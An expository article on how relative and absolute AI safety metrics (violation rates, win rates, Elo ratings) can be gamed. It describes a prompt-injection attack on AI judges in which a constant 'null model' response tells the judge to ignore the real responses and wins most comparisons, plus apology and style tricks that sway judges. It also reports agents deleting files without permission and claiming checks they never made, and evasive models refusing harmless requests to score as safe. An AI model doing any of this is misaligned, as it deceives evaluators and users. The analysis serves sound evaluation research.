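# Relative and absolute metrics in AI safety evaluation, and how each can be gamed

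## What makes a safety metric relative or absolute

AI safety evaluation tests AI systems for harmful behaviour, or for abilities that someone could use to do harm. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and governments, outside auditors and academics run them too. In many of the tests, an evaluator sends the system a set of prompts, a judge (a person or another model) checks each response against a written standard, and the evaluator combines the verdicts into a number. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule, and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on the rate of a binary outcome, such as harmful or harmless.

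A developer can report that its new model breaks the standard in 2% of responses, that it does so half as often as last year's model, or that it ranks third among twenty models on the market. The first is an absolute metric because it depends only on the model's behaviour on a fixed test under a fixed rule. The other two are relative metrics, which can change when the other models change, even if the developer's model stays the same.

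Evaluators use both kinds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that a benchmark grades responses against criteria set in advance, while an uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. The uplift study is relative because its reference is the unaided group. It underlies the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a stated baseline.

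Both relative and absolute metrics can improve when safety does not. Gaming a metric means producing such an improvement, with or without bad intent.

### Definitions and basic forms

A safety score can be written as a function m(x, R), where x is a system's behaviour on a fixed test and R is the reference, which may be one model, a set of models, a group of people or the world at a given date. The score is relative if changing R alone can change it, and absolute if m(x, R) = m(x, R′) for any two references.

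The standard absolute example is the violation rate v(x), the share of the system's responses that break the written standard. The rule has to stay fixed as well as the test. If the judge grows more lenient between one year and the next, the two years' rates are no longer values of the same metric. (A reference can also hide inside a nominally absolute score, for instance in how somebody picked the pass mark.)

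Most relative metrics take one of five forms. In the table, r is a single reference system and a lower violation rate is better.

| Form | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | v(x) − v(r) | below 0: fewer violations than r |
| Ratio | v(x) / v(r) | below 1: fewer violations than r |
| Rank | 1 + number of systems in R with a lower v than x | 1 is best |
| Percentile | 100 × (systems in R with a higher v than x) / (all systems in R) | 100 is best |
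| Win rate | (wins + ½ × ties) / (all head-to-head comparisons) | above ½: the judge prefers x more often than r |

Anyone who has the violation rates can compute a difference, ratio, rank or percentile. A win rate requires a judge to compare two responses to the same prompt and pick one, but the judge never has to decide whether either response is acceptable.

Educational testing has distinguished relative from absolute measurement since 1963, when the psychologist Robert Glaser named the absolute kind "criterion-referenced measurement". W. James Popham tells the story in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees by comparing each one with earlier trainees. Testers call this norm-referenced measurement, and it suits filling a few places with the best applicants. After the war, Glaser took up a teaching method that brought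 nearly every student close to full marks, which made such comparisons meaningless. Criterion-referenced measurement instead compares a student with a described body of knowledge. A student who correctly spells 90% of a sample from 250 set words has mastered about 90% of the list, but the same result might put that student at the 30th, 78th or 98th percentile, depending on who else took the test.

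Popham insists that the labels describe the interpretation of a test, never the test itself. A 2% violation rate can likewise be given a relative or an absolute interpretation. Glaser's difficulty also applies to safety, because evaluators hope that every system will do well, and percentiles are of little use when that happens. Percentiles are worse than useless if every system does badly, because one system still ranks at the top.

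### Three models that all get worse

Suppose models A, B and C each answer 10,000 prompts, with violation rates of 2%, 4% and 8%. Then suppose all three get worse, and either every rate doubles or every rate rises by one percentage point.

| | Rates (A, B, C) | Ranks | Ratios (B/A, C/B) | Differences (B−A, C−B) | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2%, 4%, 8% | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 4 points | 1,400 |
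| All rates double | 4%, 8%, 16% | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2 | 4, 8 points | 2,800 |
| All rates rise by one point | 3%, 5%, 9% | 1, 2, 3 | 1.67, 1.8 | 2, 4 points | 1,700 |

After the doubling, users receive twice as many harmful responses, but the ranks and ratios are unchanged. The differences do change, so an evaluator tracking them would notice a change. The one-point rise leaves the differences unchanged but changes the ratios, misleadingly for B and C, whose ratios to the model ahead improve.

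Suppose a judge prefers a safe response to an unsafe one and calls everything else a tie. A's win rate against B is then ½ + (v(B) − v(A))/2. The doubling raises it from 51% to 52%, even though A now breaks the standard twice as often.

Applying a strictly increasing function g to every system's violation rate v leaves the ranks unchanged, because v(A) < v(B) exactly when g(v(A)) < g(v(B)). The same holds for any score computed from the order alone, such as a percentile or the title of "safest model on the market". Doubling is one such function. Squaring is another, and it would reduce rates of 2%, 4% and 8% to 0.04%, 0.16% and 0.64%, a large improvement that would not change the ranks. By contrast, ratios between rates stay the same only when all the rates change by the same factor, and differences only when they all change by the same amount.

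### Why anyone compares: shared error cancels

With a weakness like that, relative metrics need a good argument in their favour, and they have one. It comes from the economics of pay. An employer wants to reward effort but sees only output, which also depends on luck, and some of that luck (a recession, a biased supervisor) hits all the workers at once. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, compared paying workers by output with paying them by rank, and showed that the common part of the luck drops out of a ranking. Applied to safety scores, their model needs two lines:

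score of A = safety of A + shared error + A's own error

score of B = safety of B + shared error + B's own error

Subtracting one model's safety score from another's removes any error the two scores share, such as the effect of a judge who is too strict with every model or a batch of prompts that happened to be easy. The result is the true gap in safety plus the difference between the errors specific to each score.

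Comparing two systems' scores removes the error they share but adds the reference's own error. Let S be the variance of the shared error and E the variance of each score's own error, with all errors independent. A single score has error variance S + E, and the gap between two scores has error variance 2E, so the comparison is less noisy whenever S is larger than E. With S = 9 and E = 1, the variances are 10 and 2. With no shared error and E = 1, they are 1 and 2, because the comparison only adds the reference's noise. Lazear and Rosen also note that a fixed standard is less noisy when there is no common error.

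Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, describe an opponent as a standard that is itself random. They prove that without a common shock, individual contracts beat the best possible tournament however many workers take part, and that the result reverses once the common shock varies enough. In a large enough group, the tournament does as well as if the employer could see the shock directly. The two-line model helps explain why. A's lead over the average of N reference systems has an error variance of E + E/N, so the noise from the references shrinks as N grows.

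The economist Bengt Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1981) that ranking workers against each other is useful only for the information it extracts. "Competition per se is worthless," he wrote. He put the condition more exactly in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), where he said that other people's results are worth using when they reveal something about the outside factors that affected the person being assessed.

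Safety differs from pay on that condition. In Green and Stokey's model, each worker's output is an individual part plus a common shock, and the rank order depends only on the individual parts. This suits the employer, because the shock is luck. In a safety evaluation, the common part may be a judge's mood, which nobody wants in the score, or a cutback in safety training by every developer, which a regulator would want to know about. Subtracting one developer's score from another's removes the common part in both cases. The doubling example follows from the same algebra as the cancellation of shared error, so the difference in scores cannot be used to tell a shared mistake in measurement from a shared decline in safety.

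In *Relative Performance Evaluation for Chief Executive Officers*, the economists Gibbons and Murphy (1990) list as one drawback of relative pay that co-workers may collude to shirk. If they all reduce their effort equally, their rankings stay the same.

A second argument for comparison is that the true level may be unknown or too expensive to measure. Lazear and Rosen note that ranking things requires less than measuring them, so rank is preferable where it is cheaper to observe than output. Safety evaluators are often in this position. A judge may easily see which of two responses would help a poisoner more without knowing how much harm either would cause. Even a precise score may not track the quantity of interest. For example, Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

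### How well the cancellation works in practice

Statisticians who work on AI evaluation routinely exploit shared error by giving two models the same questions and analysing the differences question by question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example in which this pairing cuts the variance of the estimated gap by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Pairing helps as long as the same questions tend to be hard for both models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, combines pairing with averaging over repeated measurements. In one comparison, averaging each question's result over five consecutive training checkpoints raised the z-score (the gap divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5, which made a doubtful difference clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies a paired design to changes in models'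 dispositions and adds a null test on two samples of the same model, where the true difference is zero.

Judges are a large source of shared error. In *K-Bench*, a study of AI agents, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) at the company K-Dense ran nine models on 178 real requests from scientists and had three AI judges score all 1,602 runs out of ten. A score of 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a Kendall's W of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings. But they disagreed on the level of the scores, and their averages ranged from 5.37 to 6.38. Two models reached the acceptable line on two of the judges' scores, and none did on the third's. The ranking was therefore fairly stable, but the judges didn't agree on whether any model was good enough, which is the question a safety decision usually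 depends on.

K-Bench pairs its comparisons by scoring every model on identical tasks, so Brueckner and colleagues dropped 22 of the 200 requests they had drawn because at least one model refused each of them. As they acknowledge, the benchmark therefore doesn't cover requests near a developer's safety boundary. A safety evaluator who followed the same rule would discard some of the most interesting items.

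Rankings can stay the same when the test changes, as well as when the judge changes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) discusses an experiment in which researchers followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs. Image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking held. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is stronger evidence of which classifier is better than of how often any of them will be wrong.

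This doesn't always hold. *Challenges to Evaluating the Generalization of Coreference Resolution Models* (2023) compares programs that work out which words in a text refer to the same thing. LinkAppend beat LingMess on four of five unfamiliar test sets and lost on the fifth, by 64.3 to 65.5. The test sets define the task differently, and a change of definition can favour one program, so the error is no longer shared. Rankings, like other measurements, need to be checked for whether they measure the intended thing.

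None of these ranking studies is about safety. Their reasoning should still apply to safety tests that are too hard or too easy for all systems alike. The case for applying it is weaker when models fail on different prompts, as two models with different safety training may well do.

### Four ways to a better relative score

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. Yu and colleagues see this happening in safety benchmarks with fixed metrics, along with Campbell's law, a related principle from social science that people corrupt indicators when decisions depend on them. The familiar form is what CSET calls "teaching to the test", in which a developer tunes a system to the evaluation, perhaps at the expense of other goals. This kind of gaming changes x, the system's behaviour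 on the test, and no metric is immune to it.

A relative metric can also improve while x stays the same. This happens when the reference gets worse, someone chooses a weaker reference, the make-up of the population changes, or the comparison is biased.

A relative metric can improve because its reference gets worse. If a model and its rival both have a 4% violation rate, their ratio is 1. If the rival's rate rises to 8%, the ratio falls to ½, and the first developer can truthfully advertise half as many violations as the competition. Usually the rival will have worsened without interference, but relative scoring gives people a reason to interfere. Gibbons and Murphy list sabotage of co-workers' results among its drawbacks. Direct evidence of sabotage is hard to get, so Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative performance evaluation, sabotage, and collusion*, studied cartels. Cartel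 members agree not to compete aggressively, which gives a chief executive fewer ways to hurt rivals. If owners fear sabotage, they should therefore be more willing to tie executives' pay to performance relative to rivals when their firm is in a cartel. Detected cartel members were about 60% more likely to use relative pay than other firms, and many dropped it when the authorities broke up the cartel. This is evidence more of what owners fear than of what executives do, but outside cartels, relative pay was also associated with more advertising and higher sales volumes, as we would expect if executives were sabotaging rivals by competing aggressively.

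Choosing a weaker reference is easier and requires no contact with the rival. Gibbons and Murphy give the example of a worker who applies for jobs among inept colleagues. If a developer's model violates the standard in 4% of responses and other models on the market do so in 3%, 8% and 16%, the developer can choose the 16% model as the reference and accurately report a quarter as many violations. A reader who doesn't know about the 3% model will think the developer's model compares better with its competitors than it does.

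Percentiles and ranks shift with the population, often without anyone planning it. Model C from the earlier example has a violation rate of 8%, which puts it at percentile 0 when it is compared only with A and B. If six new models enter the market, each with a violation rate of 20%, C rises to the 75th percentile because it has fewer violations than six of the eight other models. C then looks like a leader in safety, even though the average user of this market is worse off than before.

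The two-line model leaves out bias that favours one system. Unlike an error shared by both scores, this bias stays in the gap between them at full size, and adding test items does not shrink it. In K-Bench, two of the three judges were also contestants. Brueckner and colleagues calculated how much higher each of these two scored its own runs than the other judges did, after adjusting for its general strictness. The excess was a negligible 0.11 points for grok-4.5 but 0.83 points for gpt-5.6-sol, the strictest judge, which is roughly twice the gap between first and second place. That judge was the only one to rank gpt-5.6-sol first, and it gave the main competitor, claude-opus-5, an average of 6.40, while the other two gave 8.15 and 8.29. The three judges' near-perfect agreement on order barely reflects this bias, which affects only the top of the table.

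## Win rates against a baseline model

Many questions that people ask a chatbot have no single correct answer, so evaluators often have another AI model judge the responses. The most common way of doing this, according to Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, is to compare each model with one fixed reference, the baseline model. AlpacaEval, a popular test of how well chatbots follow instructions, has five steps:

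1. The evaluator gives the same 805 instructions to the tested model and the baseline model.
2. For each instruction, the evaluator puts the two responses in random order, because some judges tend to pick whichever comes first.
3. The judge, a version of GPT-4, picks the better response. In AlpacaEval 2.0 it gives a probability instead, such as 0.8 for the tested model.
4. If the two responses are identical, each model gets half a win.
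5. The average over all 805 instructions is the win rate.

A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a win rate of w into 100% − w. Running the benchmark costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes. The benchmark ranks models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two anonymous models.

A model's win rate depends heavily on the baseline. The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline, and GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons. AlpacaEval 2.0 switched to the stronger GPT-4 Turbo, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports a win rate of 23.6% for GPT-4. The judge changed too, so the baseline may not explain the whole drop, but GPT-4 had not become worse at following instructions.

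### What a win rate of 70% leaves open

Suppose a model has a 70% win rate on safety. If the judge calls a tie whenever both responses are safe or both are unsafe, as in the earlier three-model example, the model's violation rate must be 40 percentage points below the baseline's. The model's rate could be 0% and the baseline's 40%, or the model's could be 60% and the baseline's 100%.

Real judges also choose between two harmful responses, so a win rate is compatible with any violation rate. If both models explain how to make a poison, the one that leaves out a step wins. A model that complies with every dangerous request can therefore win 70% of its comparisons, or all of them, against a baseline whose answers are more harmful.

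AlpacaEval's developers advise against using it to decide whether to release a model, partly because it doesn't measure the risks a model could pose. A high win rate is weak evidence of safety even when the judges are medical experts. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blind comparisons in which clinicians picked the better of two answers to a medical question and graded both from −2 to +2, where −1 or below meant a clinically meaningful failure. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, one of the least preferred, failed in 6.8%. The models did not all face the same mix of cases, so these rates are not a fair safety ranking.

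The individual votes are better evidence because the clinician graded both answers to the same question. In a substantial share of votes, the clinician had rated the winner no safer than the loser. Elhassan and colleagues found that surface features such as length and clarity explained slightly more of the preferences than accuracy and harmlessness did.

### Winning without reading the question

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text for every instruction. Constant responses that only assured the judge that they were accurate and complete won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0.

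A response that imitated the format of the judge's prompt did much better. It contained an instruction to ignore the responses above it, followed by a fake user instruction ("Output nothing") and two empty responses. The judge evaluated the fake comparison instead of the real one, and Zheng and colleagues had arranged the text so that the null model's label won whichever order the two responses were shown in. They then improved the opening characters by random search on public instructions, without using the benchmark's own. The null model reached a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a similar benchmark with 500 instructions, it scored 83.0%.

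The trick also worked on MT-Bench, where the judge grades each response separately from 1 to 10. The null model scored 9.55, against 8.96 for the best verified model, so switching to absolute scoring would not have stopped it. A year later, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reported that near-empty answers still misled leading general-purpose judges, though judges trained to resist such answers did far better. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software company Klu, AlpacaEval's leaderboard data now include a null model in first place. Klu considers Arena-Hard-Auto better maintained, but the null model had also beaten that benchmark.

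### Length, and how to correct for it

A developer can raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval baseline, to be either concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the results with its ordinary answers. The concise version won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed version won 64.3%.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

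log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline. The length term depends on how much longer one response is than the other, and levels off for large differences. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both responses had been equally long. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

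*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the length correction needs both long and short responses from every model. If a model always writes at length, the regression can't reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality. The correction can also create a new way to game the metric. Dubois and colleagues foresaw that a developer might cut off a model's weak answers so that the regression would attribute their low scores to their shortness, and they limited the size of the length term to prevent this. Even so, the correction raised the null model's win rate by almost ten points, from 76.9%, because its text was short.

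### When the judge rates safety

Wordiness hardly affects AI judges' verdicts on safety, but apologies do. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 AI judges on responses to 576 prompts about topics such as misinformation and self-harm. In one experiment, each judge compared a response with a copy that added an opening apology for being unable to answer. In the paper's example, the apology precedes a set of tweets promoting the chemtrail conspiracy theory. The two versions are equally unsafe, so the right verdict is a tie.

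GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic copy safer, with wins exceeding losses by 97 percentage points. For GPT-4o, the margin was 83 points. Command R Plus gave almost perfect ties, while the smaller Command R favored the copy without the apology by 49 points. The effect was smaller when the judges compared responses from two different models, as they would in a real evaluation. Adding the apology to one model's responses then raised its win rate by up to 15 points, and the order of the responses could shift the result by almost 30 points. Using a panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases, reduced both effects but did not eliminate them.

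These judges all date from 2024 or earlier, but research from 2026 finds that AI judges of safety are still unreliable, including when they see one response at a time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a judge that accepted step-by-step instructions for an unauthorised deepfake advertising campaign because they ended with a section on ethics. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found that rewording safety policies without changing their content flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts on AI agents, beyond the judges' ordinary inconsistency. By contrast, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, found that 13 judges rarely changed their verdicts when given a definition of safety that differed from their own. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge is applying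 the written standard.

The reliability of AI judges also varies with the kind of harm. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), they are better at spotting explicit harm such as violence than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. They do worst on responses to deliberate attacks on a model's safeguards, where *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) puts them only slightly above chance. Using an absolute metric, such as a violation rate, does not make such a judge's results more trustworthy. However, evaluators can correct the rate for the judge's errors by checking a sample of its verdicts against human labels, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends.

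### Pairwise against single-response judging

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges are easier to mislead when they compare two responses than when they score each one separately. The researchers had four open-weight models judge pairs of responses from MT-Bench. They then told another model to rewrite each losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, while keeping its facts and any mistakes unchanged. The rewriting flipped the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge saw both responses together, but in only 9% when it scored each separately from 1 to 7 and the preference was inferred from the scores.

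In a second experiment, a program had confirmed that both responses met every formatting instruction, so they were equally good. Judges who scored the responses separately gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. When comparing the two directly, the judges could declare a tie but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases. Finally, Tripathi and colleagues made the responses of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive. Those models climbed sharply in the pairwise ranking and moved less in the score-based ranking.

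The judges assessed instruction-following rather than safety, and none were GPT models, but the pattern fits the apology experiment. When two responses are equal in substance, style decides the winner. Separate scoring probably does better partly because a seven-point scale is so coarse that a small bias often doesn't change the score, though the scale also hides small real differences.

### A model that evades every question

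If a model declines every question in a harmlessness test, and the baseline answers every question but breaks the standard in 4% of its responses, the evasive model's win rate depends almost entirely on the judge's instructions.

| Instruction to the judge | Evasive model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the safer response; call two safe responses a tie | 52% |
| Pick the safer response, with no ties; a refusal counts as safer than any answer | 100% |
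| Prefer safe to unsafe; between two safe responses, prefer the one that engages with the question | 4% |

Crowdworkers asked to choose the more harmless response probably rewarded evasive models, so for *Constitutional AI* (2022) researchers at Anthropic told them to prefer thoughtful harmless responses to evasive ones. The harmlessness ratings fitted to these choices were much closer together than in earlier work. The researchers suspected that the new instruction had lowered the rating of the model trained to be both helpful and harmless, which was often evasive, and raised the rating of the model trained only to be helpful. Annotators for *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of human preferences, similarly had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one and prefer a safe answer with useful advice to a bare refusal.

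The third instruction is better for users, but it changes the meaning of the score. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model that had become less helpful also scored lower on harmlessness, because the crowdworkers marked down evasive responses. A reader who saw only the harmlessness score might conclude that the model had become more dangerous.

An absolute violation rate doesn't solve the problem either. The evasive model would score 0%, and so would a null model that always returned the same harmless text. Evaluators who use violation rates therefore need a second measure, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests.

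### Preferences that run in a circle

Ranking models by win rates against one baseline assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This assumption can be false even when the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose a test has equal numbers of prompts about weapons, fraud and self-harm. From safest to least safe, the models rank A, B, C on weapons; B, C, A on fraud; and C, A, B on self-harm. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts.

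| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (67%) | A (50%) | B (33%) |
| B | A (67%) | B (50%) | C (33%) |
| C | B (67%) | C (50%) | A (33%) |

Each developer can come first by choosing the right baseline, and can truthfully report that its model won 67% of its comparisons.

AI judges also produce circular preferences within a single prompt. Xu and colleagues found contradictory preferences among three models on 4% to 8% of AlpacaEval prompts when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and on 21% to 23% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. With GPT-4 Turbo, contradictions were most common when the three models were similar in quality, which is when people most need help choosing between them. Giving the judge the option of a tie made contradictions more likely.

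These contradictions mostly disappeared when results were averaged over all the prompts. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no complete circle among them, as long as they averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders of presentation. The choice of baseline still affected the rankings, however. When they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout. On average, any two of the resulting rankings put 61% of models in the same position. Some of these changes may be swaps between nearly equal models, but a claim to be "second safest" could easily depend on such a swap. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting a rating to all the results. This removes the need to choose a single baseline, though the ratings are still relative.

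### Do judges compare better than they grade?

Defenders of win rates reply that comparing two things is easier than grading one. Several studies of AI judges support them. *Who can we trust?* (2026) reports that earlier research found comparisons tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgment, though it notes the problem of circular preferences. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) gives a similar summary of research on grading essays and other texts.

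Direct comparison has the clearest advantage when scores are too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores were tied even though one response was truly better. Direct comparison produced a verdict on 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which two judges were both more accurate when comparing than when scoring. The gap was wider for the stronger judge, which scored most descriptions near the top or bottom of the scale, producing many ties.

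These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues. Comparing responses directly can reveal a real difference that scores on a scale hide, but it tends to produce a false one when there is little or no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges' scores did not differ significantly between two sets of responses, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same judges still picked winners when they had to compare, and often picked different ones when asked again.

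Win rates also have a theoretical defence. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) proves that only a form of win rate respects both the preferences in a set of comparisons and how often each response occurs in it. The proof starts from data that record only which of two responses somebody preferred. A violation rate cannot be calculated from such data, because they do not show whether either response was acceptable.

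For safety, there is little evidence that comparing responses is more reliable than judging them one at a time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that their judges agreed with human annotators on which response was safer only 62% to 71% of the time. They note that other researchers had reported much higher agreement when judges assessed the safety of one response at a time. Comparison is the harder task, since a judge who can answer "A", "B" or "tie" has more ways to disagree than one who answers "safe" or "unsafe". But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a "safe" or "unsafe" answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest narrowing the question further by asking the judge whether a response contains a specific kind of harm, such as misinformation or violence.

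## Elo-style ratings from public comparison arenas

Comparing every model with every other, as Xu and colleagues recommend, produces a large table of results, which a rating condenses into one number per model. The best-known ratings of chatbots come from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026 (Arena, 2026). Simon Willison's *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) noted that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

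### From votes to points

The Elo system, which chess made famous, and the Bradley-Terry model both give each competitor a rating R and predict results from the gap between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A's rating is 100 points above B's, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A's chance of winning is 1/1.56, or about 64%. A 400-point gap gives 91%. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that Elo gives recent results more weight, while Bradley-Terry weights all results equally. Arena now uses Bradley-Terry and converts the results to Elo's range.

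A program fits the ratings by choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. If model A wins 64 of 100 votes against model B, the gap between them is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. The program can also compare two models that were never matched directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them. Gaps near the top are small. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arena's first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the 20th, which corresponds to only 56 points.

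Adding a constant c to every rating doesn't change the predictions, because (R_B + c) − (R_A + c) = R_B − R_A. The votes therefore can't determine where zero is. Hays and colleagues note that the program needs an extra rule to fix the scale, such as requiring the ratings to sum to zero. A rating of 1,200 can be interpreted only relative to the other ratings, and no particular rating indicates that a model is safe.

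In the example of the three models that all got worse, doubling every violation rate raised A's win rate against B from 51% to 52% and its lead from 7 rating points to 14.

### Ratings for harmlessness, and what voters judge

Anthropic used such ratings for safety early on. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers choose between two responses, both in ordinary conversations and in ones where they tried to provoke harmful answers, and reported the models' ratings in Elo points. *Constitutional AI*, later that year, gave models separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. One of its charts assigned zero to the model that the new training method started from. A model at +100 on that chart would win about 64% of harmlessness comparisons with the starting model, but the chart couldn't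 show whether the starting model was harmless enough to use.

Arena's voters write their own prompts and pick the response they prefer, without judging harmlessness separately. Someone who asks for help with a scam will probably vote for the model that helps, and the scam's victims have no vote. The prompts also cover risks unevenly. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards software developers, and cites a released sample of 33,000 items with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

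Voters may also miss false statements. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with checks on whether the claims in a response are true. Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims for these checks. It gives them a default weight of 25%, which it considers enough to keep an inaccurate model from the top. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), the feature started as an optional setting, so readers had to switch it on to see its effect on the ranking.

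Some arenas test safety, and not all of them use Elo-style ratings. Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard*, which ran in 2025, ranked models by how often attacks on AI agents succeeded. In one version of the table, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet model came first with 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 chats, or 1.45%. The tenth model's rate was 3.32%. If a judge had compared the two models' results and called a tie whenever both resisted or both failed, their Elo ratings would have been less than 7 points apart, even though the tenth model failed more than twice as often. The attack success rate is more informative here, but it isn't fully absolute either, because the attacks aren't fixed and a model's rate can rise when attackers improve.

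In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which draws on users' sessions with AI agents. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists the index's three signals as unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. Arena (2026) reported that alignment was improving from one generation of models to the next, but that even frontier models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. A model can therefore rank first on such an index and still behave in both of these ways.

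### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The most detailed criticism of Arena came in April 2025, when Singh and colleagues published an audit covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined Arena's public data with their own records, including about 5,800 comparisons they collected from the site between January and March 2025. As they disclose in the paper, many of them worked at Cohere, which had several models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared less often than its competitors.

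Singh and colleagues mainly objected to private testing, which let a developer enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each scored and publish only the best. To identify the developers, they asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a developer when its answers were consistent. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google. Variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. They acknowledge that their method is approximate, and the period happened to include a large Meta launch.

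LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It said that the policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for companies such as OpenAI and xAI. But LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear and that a smaller developer could easily have missed the opportunity.

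### The best of 27

Publishing only the best variant raises the score even when all the variants are equally good. Each variant's rating includes some luck, because a limited number of people vote on it, and choosing the highest rating means choosing the luckiest variant. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the expected score of the best of N variants is the average plus a multiple of s:

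| Variants tested | Expected lead of the best over the average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s |
| 27 | 2.00 s |
| 50 | 2.25 s |

The standard error of a rating, s, shrinks as votes accumulate. After 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known, s is about 11 points, so the highest-rated of 27 identical variants would appear, on average, about 22 points better than it is. After 3,000 votes, s is about 6 points and this overestimate is about 13.

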